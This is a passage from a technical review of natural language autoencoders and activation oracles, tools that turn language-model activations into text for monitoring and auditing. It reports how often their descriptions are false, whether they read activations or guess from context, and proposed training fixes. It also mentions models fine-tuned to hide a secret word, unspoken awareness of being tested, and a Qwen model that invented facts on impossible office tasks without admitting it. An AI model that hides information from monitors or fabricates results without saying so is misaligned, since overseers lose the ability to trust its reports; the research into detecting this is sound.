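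Ordinary descriptions, false descriptions and loose imitations all scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on the same target. It seems that many quite different texts reconstruct an activation about equally well, and that the warm start largely determines which kind the verbalizer writes.

All of these runs used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 gets far more right (24–64%, compared with 7.6%), even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different judges, instructions and passages, and the same FVE may be harder to reach on one model than on another. But the gap is large enough that a better target model and more training data probably do help. Nobody has published the false-start experiment for a large model, so we don't know whether descriptions that start false would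 stay false there too.

### Changing one claim in a description

Someone who uses an NLA to monitor a model usually wants to know whether a specific statement is true, such as whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright, rather than which activation a text belongs to. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï points out that training never involves choosing between such alternatives. It compares the reconstructor's prediction with one activation and never requires a competing description to score worse.

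Denamganaï tested the NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 real conversations, with one activation from near the end of each. It would take too many people to judge so many texts, so a "surrogate" stands in for the human monitor. The surrogate is the NLA's own reconstructor. It turns a candidate text c into a vector and scores it by the cosine similarity to the true activation h:

score = cos(R(c), h)

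The surrogate has two advantages over a human reader. It was trained together with the verbalizer, so it can decode any conventions that emerged between them, and its score uses the true activation, which a person could not interpret.

Another language model then wrote altered versions of each description, changing a single claim in each and keeping 96–98% of the tokens. In one case it replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Some changes only substituted a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so the main comparison used only the versions that a separate judge had confirmed as different in meaning, which were about half of them.

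| Comparison | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original beats descriptions of other conversations | 320 of 320 | 50% |
| Original picks out its activation among 40 | 0.950 | 0.025 |
| Rival with one changed claim picks out the same activation | 0.949 | 0.025 |
| Original beats a rival with one changed claim | 60.2% | 50% |

The descriptions identify their activations almost perfectly, even with a claim changed. The surrogate does little better than chance at choosing between the original description and the rival. With only 35 conversations, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance.

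Changing one token hardly increases the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction nearly at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees, and the change moves it by 1.6 degrees, so the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for rival descriptions with one changed claim was also 0.06 degrees. Substituting the description of another conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees.

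Rewording the description without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim did. The surrogate's error was therefore lower for a false description in nearly the original words than for a true one in different words. A typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards another conversation's description, which agrees with Anthropic's paraphrase test, so the effect of rewording doesn't imply that the NLA uses a private code. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction 15.2% of the way. A few paraphrases distorted it far more than the rest, and their wording did not distinguish them from the others.

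There was also a faint sign that a description's truth affects the result. When Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false, the original description beat the altered one between 48% and 51% of the time. He had predicted that fluent false descriptions would be harder to reject than these mechanical edits, but the surrogate rejected the fluent ones slightly more often.

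This study assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true and the edited one is false. But Zhang and Turner found that most claims made by a similar NLA for the same model were implausible. If the original claim was wrong, the edit replaced one falsehood with another, and there is no reason to expect the surrogate to favor either. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims. Restricting the comparison to claims that the conversation confirms would settle this.

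The surrogate may also not be the best reader. Denamganaï trained a simple probe on the reconstructor's output to tell original descriptions from superficially altered ones. It was right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for cosine similarity. Perhaps the output contains information about single claims that cosine similarity misses, but he has not yet tried the probe on the false rivals. The study also doesn't show how well an NLA handles claims about what the target intends, because every rival differed in a claim about the conversation.

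To test such claims, Šekrst and Geld propose editing the clause that states the activation's role, then steering with the edited description as in the rhyme experiment. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score did not support the clause, and the researcher marks it as unverified. Otherwise, the researcher steers the target to test whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. The small angles complicate this test, because rewording a sentence can move the reconstruction as much as changing its meaning, and the steering vector may then mostly reflect the choice of words. Averaging over several descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed "reward" to "penalty", should reduce this problem.

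## Whether the companion reads the activation or guesses from context

A companion's description can be true even if the companion guessed it. Companions that write text are language models, so they have learned a lot about what people write and how AI assistants behave. If a companion can recover the general content of the input from an activation, it can infer the rest from what it has learned. The accuracy premise may then hold even though the source premise fails.

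### The reporter problem

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, described this problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will record. A second network, the reporter, receives the system's internal activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

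Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the system's activations represent. The other works out what the cameras show and answers as a person watching the footage would. Their answers differ only when the system has information that people lack, for instance when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People most need a reporter in these cases, but they can't use such cases for training because they don't know the right answers.

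The sentence about the cat is a smaller example of the problem. Suppose the target misreads it and represents the subject as plural at "mice". A companion that translates the activation would answer "plural", while one that recovers the words and analyses the grammar itself would answer "singular". When the target reads a sentence correctly, both companions give the same answer and have the same loss, so training on such sentences favours neither.

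The guessing reporter in the 2021 example has to learn how people would answer, but a companion that starts out as a language model has mostly learned this already.

### Companions trained to answer questions

In *Neurons to Words*, an early example of this approach, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger trained language models to interpret the first layer of a small image network that recognises handwritten digits. They turned each of the layer's 1,568 activations into one of five letters, from "z" for zero to "v" for very high, and followed the letters with a list of the shapes in the image, such as one corner and two diagonals. The language models learned to predict the whole sequence, so they were partly trained to predict the activations themselves.

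On new artificial images, the interpreters reached 80% accuracy. But the labels list the shapes in the image, and the first layer of an image network computes little more than filtered copies of the image. The result shows that the shapes can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses them to recognise digits. Puglisi and colleagues compared their interpreters only with untrained versions of the same models, so it isn't clear how well a model would have done if given the image instead of the activations.

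LatentQA, a 2024 method, applies question answering to language models. Its training data come from conversations in which the target has an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The companion receives the target's activations and answers a question about how the target will behave. A model that has read the instruction writes the correct answers, so they reflect what a reader would expect of the target, as in the reporter problem.

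The activation oracles that Anthropic describes also train on this data, as well as on yes-or-no questions about texts and on predicting the words before or after an activation's position. They performed better with more training data and with more varied data. Researchers tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep a secret or to behave badly. To find a secret word, they took the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, although they had not trained on activations from the fine-tuned models.

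This is some of the best evidence that companions can read information from activations. If the target hasn't given any hints when its turn begins, the oracle can't get the secret word from the text or its general knowledge.

Anthropic warns that oracles may be too expressive. A target's activations may encode several clues to a user's nationality without encoding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to report nationality could infer it from these clues, and a researcher would wrongly believe that the target had inferred it.

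Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoder makes this kind of inference easier to spot. Its encoder passes on a few active concepts per token and never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit an expected answer. The encoder and decoder first train together on web text passages split into three 16-token parts. The target processes the first two parts, the encoder reads the target's activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third from the encoder's concepts. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

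The labels for these questions fit the source premise better than LatentQA's do. They come from conversations in which the target's answers to several questions consistently revealed its assumption about the user. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 user attributes and tested it on gender and age. With enough pretraining, it did about as well as a LatentQA companion that received the full activations.

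A researcher can trace the decoder's answers back to concepts, but the decoder may still add its own inferences. In one test question, the target had information implying that its user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Either these labels are too narrow or the decoder inferred the gender from concepts for men's names. In another case, the target refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder cited legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which makes a pure guess less likely but doesn't show that liability influenced the refusal.

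### Learning to copy the preceding text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA training prepares a model to answer questions about activations. They took the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 at four points in its training and trained each version further on the LatentQA data. For comparison, they prepared other copies of Opus with PastLens, a task that requires less compute. In PastLens, the model receives an activation and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before it.

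Every oracle that started from a verbalizer did better than one trained on the questions alone, but oracles that started from PastLens often did about as well. More reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and a verbalizer given only the warm start sometimes led to a better oracle than later versions did.

Both kinds of preparation may mainly teach a model to use an activation placed among its inputs. An oracle may also be able to answer the test questions by recovering the text and reasoning about it, in which case practice at copying text is good preparation. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

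Two oracles trained on millions of PastLens examples ignored the question in one test and tried to write out the preceding tokens. Rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by around 10%. On a test item about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such inventions harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because the question already suggests a plausible answer. If a researcher asks whether the target represents the user as Russian, an oracle could answer yes without finding any evidence in the activation.

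### Answering without the activation

A simple way to check for guessing is to give a model the input text and the question, but no activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this check in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using a test that earlier papers had used to evaluate companions. The input names a subject, such as a country, food, athlete, product or star, and the companion has to supply a related fact, such as the country's currency.

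The experiment tested a companion trained on LatentQA data. It also tested Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a model that has had no extra training and lets that model complete a prompt. The target and the companion were copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The figures below are average accuracies over six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
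| Companion trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The companions must have read something from the activations, since they had no other way to learn which country or athlete was meant. But the test can't show that they read anything more. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, then had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama's average accuracy was again 0.64, so a companion could have reached its score by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

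To separate the companion's knowledge from the target's, researchers fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted common associations with the person's name. The LatentQA companion named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as a model that had only the text. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the result, the companion's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests that it was guessing from the names rather than reading the target's knowledge. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, both companions scored zero on every question.

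They then fine-tuned the companion on made-up facts of this kind about a larger set of people. The scores below are averages over six attributes.

| Who had learned the facts | LatentQA companion | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and companion | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Companion only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The companions did at least as well when the target had learned nothing about these people as when it had learned the facts. Some of the correct answers in the second row are probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But a companion that produced only facts the target had learned should have produced none in the last row.

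The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret, because a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only about 0.25 in the experiment where both models had learned the facts. The target may retrieve a person's favourite food only when needed, in which case its activations may not have contained much for a companion to read. The experiments also used small models and did not include NLAs.

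### Whether a model is its own best interpreter

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a larger, more knowledgeable model was not the better interpreter, although it should have been if companions relied only on general knowledge. They trained several language models to take the vector of an SAE feature from Llama-3.1-8B in place of an embedding and write the feature's existing label. There was no input text to recover, so any specific information had to come from the vector.

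The trained models described new features, and each description was scored by how closely it matched the existing label. The models also described whole activations, which had not been part of their training. Those descriptions were scored by the correlation between the real values and the values a simulator predicted from the description. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Model writing the description | New features | Whole activations |
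|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning they can learn to explain themselves better than other models can. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the target. The advantage apparently comes from having similar activations, so that a vector represents roughly the same thing in both models. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model supports this. Its activations are longer, so it needs a trained map to convert the target's vectors. It scored 64 on new features when the map started from random values, and 74 when the researchers had first trained the map to align the two models'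 activations.

This is good but limited evidence for the source premise. The descriptions depend on information in the vector that a less compatible model can't use as well, but the labels only describe which inputs activate a feature. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict how the target's output changes when someone replaces an activation or removes part of the input, and they report an advantage for self-explanation there too.

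### Mathematics without written steps

A harder test is whether a description reveals reasoning that isn't in the text. In 2026, researchers tested this with the NLAs released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the target models about 900 competition problems and required them to answer immediately, with no written working. The verbalizer then described the activation at the last position before the answer, and a language model graded the description.

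Before grading any text, the researchers checked whether reconstructions were precise enough to distinguish one problem from another. They took one problem, about how many cans of soup a dollar buys, and varied the price. Always predicting the average activation for these variants gave a smaller error than any of the three NLAs. Across the whole set of problems, predicting the average also gave a smaller error than Qwen's NLA.

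An NLA can have a high FVE on ordinary text and still fail this check. Suppose the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 1 on ordinary text, and the NLA's average error is 0.3. Its FVE is 0.7. If the variants of one problem differ from their own mean by only 0.1, and the NLA's error stays the same, then

FVE = 1 − 0.3/0.1 = −2

Descriptions can contain information about the variants even when the FVE is negative. Gemma's NLA clearly distinguished the variants to some extent, Llama's barely did, and Qwen's apparently didn't. But the errors were larger than the differences a reader would want to know about.

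The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statement, without any activation. A single invented description usually reconstructed the activation less well than the verbalizer's description, but the best of ten matched it. Picking the best requires the true activation, but that choice can add only about 3.3 bits of information. So the reconstruction score can't rule out that the verbalizer recovered the problem and invented the working.

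The descriptions themselves were most useful when the target was right. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems.

| Description | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the target's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles it out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Contains reasonably coherent working | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

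Someone who knew only the problem would also find it easier to invent steps that lead to the right answer than to a particular wrong one. The pattern is therefore consistent with guessing, but also with a target that solves some problems by a sensible method and has no method for the others. The verbalizer reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so the target may not have computed its answer by then.

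An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer evidence of guessing. When it received activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that ended in the correct answer, just as often for problems that Qwen had got badly wrong.

One of the most promising descriptions shows how hard a single case is to judge. Gemma gave a wrong answer that was the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. According to the description, the model was looking for such a number. When the researchers removed this mistake from the description and steered Gemma with the difference, Gemma gave the correct answer. But a vector made the same way from another problem also corrected the answer 17% of the time. Claude Opus easily guessed the mistake without the description, and Gemma mentioned "Carmichael" in three of ten descriptions that it invented from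 the problem and the answer. The description may well be right, but a good reader could have written it without the activation.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A companion might still help researchers even if much of what it writes could be guessed from context. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companions help an investigator predict how a model would respond to a different prompt.

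Their automated pipeline looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user messages, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

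Karvonen and colleagues turned each edit into a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the transcript and the claim. In the others, it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

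They scored the estimates by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a companion changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and the settings, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B and with investigators from two other companies. Another Claude model spent a night tuning the prompts and settings, but this didn't help either.

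The companions influenced the investigator's answers, but helpful and misleading outputs roughly cancelled out. The outputs almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. The investigator had to infer the connection, which it could do just as well from the transcript.

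The researchers were probably not biased against these tools, since Karvonen helped develop activation oracles and his three co-authors all worked on the NLA paper. They suggest that companions did better in earlier audits because the targets had been fine-tuned to have a secret, which appears in the companion's output as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the target's behavior is usually something in the prompt, so a companion that mentions it adds no new information.

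Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contribute to finding new hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the switch to Russian, to two Claude models that predate the paper. In at least 60% of attempts, each model named the cause reported in the paper among its first three guesses. Whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. A tool can still be useful if it makes one of three plausible guesses stand out.

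The negative result is limited because all the behaviours had causes that a change to the prompt could reveal, so a careful reader of the transcript had a good chance of finding them. Nobody knows how much better a perfect companion could have done. Researchers most want companions for questions that no simple edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues consider the failure a bad sign for such cases, but it isn't a direct test of them.

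They also tested for privileged access by training two models to predict the effects of prompt edits. Each model trained once on data about itself and once on the same kind of data about the other model. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Li, Guo and colleagues found when they removed part of the input, though the two studies used different models and edits. It is easier to reconcile with their results on feature descriptions, since a model may be good at reading vectors from its own activation space without being better than other models at explaining its own behaviour.

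### Controls for a convincing test

The most basic control is a second companion that receives the input text instead of the activation, with the same architecture, training questions and answer length limit. If it does as well as the first, the test provides no evidence that the activation supplied anything beyond the text. For an NLA, the equivalent control is a description that another model writes from the text. Researchers should compare single descriptions as well as the best of several, because choosing the best already uses the true activation.

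The measure of unspoken test awareness in Claude needs this control. Someone reading the transcripts could probably tell many tests from real use, so a verbalizer might produce the same contrast by recovering the text and classifying it as a test or real use.

A companion that reads activations can outperform a text-only one only if the target's activations contain something that the text doesn't reveal. Researchers can create such cases by fine-tuning a copy of the target on a false fact, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and giving the same sentence to the original and the copy. A companion that has never trained on the false fact should report "Paris" from one activation and "Lyon" from the other. Researchers should first use a probe to confirm that the two activations differ in this respect, since otherwise the companion's failure would mean little. The reverse experiment, in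 which only the companion is trained on the false fact, shows how often it answers from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest a version without implanted facts, using inputs that the target and the companion would already answer differently.

Fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to read, so a convincing test should also include ordinary mistakes. A good reader can guess the target's answer from context when that answer is right, but can't easily describe how the target reached a particular wrong answer, as a successful companion would. The researchers would still need to give a strong model the problem and the wrong answer, as in the Carmichael case, and check whether it produces the same explanation.

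Testing claims about fine details requires comparing nearly identical inputs. For the soup problem, researchers could swap the descriptions of two variants and check whether each activation's own description gives the better reconstruction. For companions that answer questions, they could ask about several alternatives in the same neutral wording, such as whether the target represents the user as Russian, Spanish or Korean. A companion that answers yes to all three is responding to the question rather than the activation. If it picks Russian, researchers can repeat the questions with an activation from an unrelated conversation to see whether the answer depends on the activation.

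## Changing the training to get fewer false claims

An NLA description can be useful and false at the same time. One passage gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated a text about somebody's real name, but it offered three different names, all of them wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues therefore had a language model judge descriptions in three separate ways, with different information each time:

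- Usefulness: the judge receives only the description and answers questions, such as what the passage is about, which of ten continuations is the real one, or whether the target answered, refused or asked for clarification.
- Support: the judge also receives the passage, splits the description into claims and checks each one. It skips claims about upcoming text and about the target's hidden computation.
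- Writing: the judge receives only the description and counts defects, such as unfinished sentences, repetition and statements that conflict.

They tested four NLAs that Anthropic's team had released for open models.

| Target | Questions about the passage | Right continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
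| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

In every case, the passages supported fewer than a quarter of the claims. For Qwen, they supported 7.4%, close to the 7.6% that Zhang and Turner found plausible for a similar NLA, using a different judge.

A description might do well on the usefulness questions by conveying only the topic. To test for this, Lek and colleagues paired similar passages that give different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent the book. The judge answered once with the passage's own description and once with the other passage's. With the passage's own description, the judge improved on guessing by 0.31–0.49 nats late in training, up from 0.19–0.29 after the warm start. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and certainty on a two-way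 question is worth 0.69 nats more than a guess. The descriptions therefore contain details beyond the topic. But the harm done by the other passage's description grew much more, from 0.44–0.83 nats to 0.91–1.86.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for a Qwen, a Gemma and an Apertus model and followed them through training. The FVE rose along with an index that averages the relative growth of unsupported claims and of writing defects, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Writing defects probably account for most of the index's rise, since they increased by 0.7 to 1.0 per description, to about 1.5, while the share of unsupported claims grew by at most 11 percentage points. These correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims, because any two quantities that rise during the same run will correlate.

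### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to squared error, which can give no credit for true and useful information. An NLA scales activations to length 1, and here its predictions have length 1 too. The squared error between an activation h and a prediction u is then 2 − 2h·u. A text z usually fits several possible activations. If μ is their mean, the reconstructor does best by predicting a vector in the direction of μ, and its average error is

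lowest average squared error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Only the mean of the possible activations matters, however they are spread around it. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1).

| Text | Possible activations | Mean | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
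| "Right or left" | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |

The texts "right or up" and "right or left" each rule out two of the four activations. The first gets a large reward, but the second gets none because the two remaining vectors cancel. A verbalizer that could detect only whether the activation was horizontal would therefore get no reward for reporting it.

The example proves that squared error can miss information, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real activations, which have thousands of dimensions and are rarely exact opposites.

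### Removing noise with the text as a guide

Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a different task. It receives the text together with a corrupted copy of the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise, and it has to work out what the noise was. With a small b the copy is nearly clean, and with a large b it is nearly all noise.

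Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the corrupted copy is (0.55, 0.5) after division by a. Without a text, the reconstructor should give "right" a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. Its best estimate is a compromise, (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "right or left", which gave no improvement before, now rules out "up". The probability of "right" rises to 96%, the estimate moves to (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.01.

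The verbalizer's reward adds up the error over all noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ, where λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 to 8

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Apart from a term that is the same for every text, R is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text. In the four-direction example, "right or left" gains about log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it halves the number of possibilities.

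The reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. It can ignore the text, and so bypass the bottleneck, only when this copy is nearly clean, and then all texts score about the same. When the copy is nearly all noise, the task goes back to predicting the mean. About 96% of the variation in reward between competing texts came from the middle half of the range of noise levels.

The warm start for the verbalizer and the reinforcement learning algorithm stay the same. The three retrained models gave these results, with the behaviour score (answer, refuse or clarify) on a scale to 100:

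| Target and method | Unsupported claims | Writing defects | Questions about the passage | Right continuation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9 |
| Gemma, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8 |
| Apertus, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6 |
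| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6 |

The share of unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness. The largest loss, four points on behaviour for Apertus, could be due to chance, since that test has only 248 conversations. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the usual rise in unsupported claims, keeping their share near or below its level after the warm start. Most claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues warn that the runs differed in technical ways besides the reward, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

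The new reward does not favour true descriptions over false ones, because it depends only on which activations are paired with which texts. Swapping all the descriptions of cats with those of dogs would leave it unchanged once the reconstructor had adapted. The four-direction argument explains why useful information went unrewarded, but not why false details should become rarer. Because the judge skipped claims about hidden computation, the improvement has been shown only for claims about the passage.

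### Checking claims against the passage

A more direct approach is to reward true claims. A forum post from July 2026, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, describes a simple version for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It adds a reward term for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the passage. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419.

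Before the change, about 90% of the specific claims were unsupported, but the reconstructor still relied on them. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22, whereas rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. This suggests that false details can act as signals, the second of Zhang and Turner's two explanations, and that true details could carry the information just as well. But this is one informal experiment with a low FVE, and a verbalizer can raise its score on exact matches by mentioning fewer names.

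Single claims seem to matter much less. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes noticeably lowered the reconstruction score, though the test is insensitive and probably misses some. This is compatible with the earlier result, which came from changing all the details at once. Ordinary training therefore puts very little pressure on the verbalizer to correct any one detail.

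Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The score improved, but an independent check of individual claims showed no change. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 as a fact-checker. It received the passage, four sampled continuations and a group of descriptions, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. The continuations let it check claims about what comes next, so a description that correctly anticipates a rabbit isn't marked down because the passage hasn't mentioned one yet. The reward became

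reward = −squared error + 0.0213 · (s − 5)/4

The constant makes fact-checking account for roughly half of the variation in reward.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One passage was an announcement of a Korean language programme event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The supervised NLA gave a safer but much less informative description, of an event involving "Korean language or cultural participation" in a "likely university setting".

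The researchers therefore trained for the usual 500 steps, then added the fact-checking for only 50 more. Claims about the passage became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on Claude's scale. The NLA became somewhat worse at detecting concepts injected into the activations, but the researchers found no other meaningful loss.

The fact-checker can judge only claims that the text confirms or contradicts. Under its instructions, claims about the model's inner state receive no reward or penalty, so training doesn't improve the claims an auditor most wants to rely on. A reader might trust those claims more because the claims around them have become accurate.

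Fact-checking can also weaken the premise that the verbalizer's claims come from the activation. If a passage concerns a Korean dynasty and the activation doesn't specify which king the passage mentions, the verbalizer can earn a reward by naming the most likely one. The claim will often be true of the passage, but it won't come from the activation. Lek and colleagues considered supervising with the passage and raised the same concern, that it would bias descriptions away from what the activation alone can supply.

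Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggests training on pairs of a true description and a false rival. In a standard form of such a loss, the penalty would be

max(0, γ − score of the true description + score of the false rival)

The penalty disappears once the true description beats the false one by a margin γ. Until then, it trains the two networks to make small differences in content matter. Denamganaï has not tested the idea on an NLA. It also requires someone to know which description is true, so it has the same difficulty with claims about the target's intentions.

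### Wider inputs and tests closer to an audit

A description can also fail because the verbalizer never received the relevant information. Besides the 28-layer input described earlier, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer a summary of the preceding text. The summary is a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier positions. The weights are learned and depend on how well each earlier activation matches the current one.

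They compared the versions on tests modelled on what auditors do. One tests whether descriptions contain information that the target can't or won't state: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B answered these questions under 32 different wordings, once from the text itself and once from NLA descriptions of four to eight activations. It did better from the descriptions with almost every wording. This is good evidence that activations contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader may not need an NLA to find this information.

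Another test checks whether a description of an activation reveals why the target made a mistake. The researchers showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. When Qwen chose the marked answer, the square had caused the error if Qwen got the question right without it, but not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then had to decide which had happened, using a description of the activation at the last square. The answer is a fact about the target's behaviour, whereas in most earlier tests it was a fact about the text.

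To test for dishonesty, the researchers gave Qwen office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented the missing fact without admitting it. Some descriptions revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records". Results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare NLA designs.

The version that combined all layers, the summary of earlier positions and the brief fact-checking beat the ordinary NLA on most tests. The summary clearly helped only with identifying a book's period. None of the changes improved detection of misleading hints or the author's age.

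More training didn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve runs, three for each of four designs. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. From step 100 to step 500, the descriptions continued to improve at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at identifying a book's period and naming a plausible method for a maths problem. The reconstruction reward improved throughout.

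Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why information may be missing from descriptions. First, the activation may not contain it. This could explain the hint test, since Karvonen and colleagues also found that companions didn't help predict the effects of changed prompts. Second, the information may be there but contribute so little to reconstruction that other content takes its place in the 150 available tokens. Third, the verbalizer may need more training to express it.

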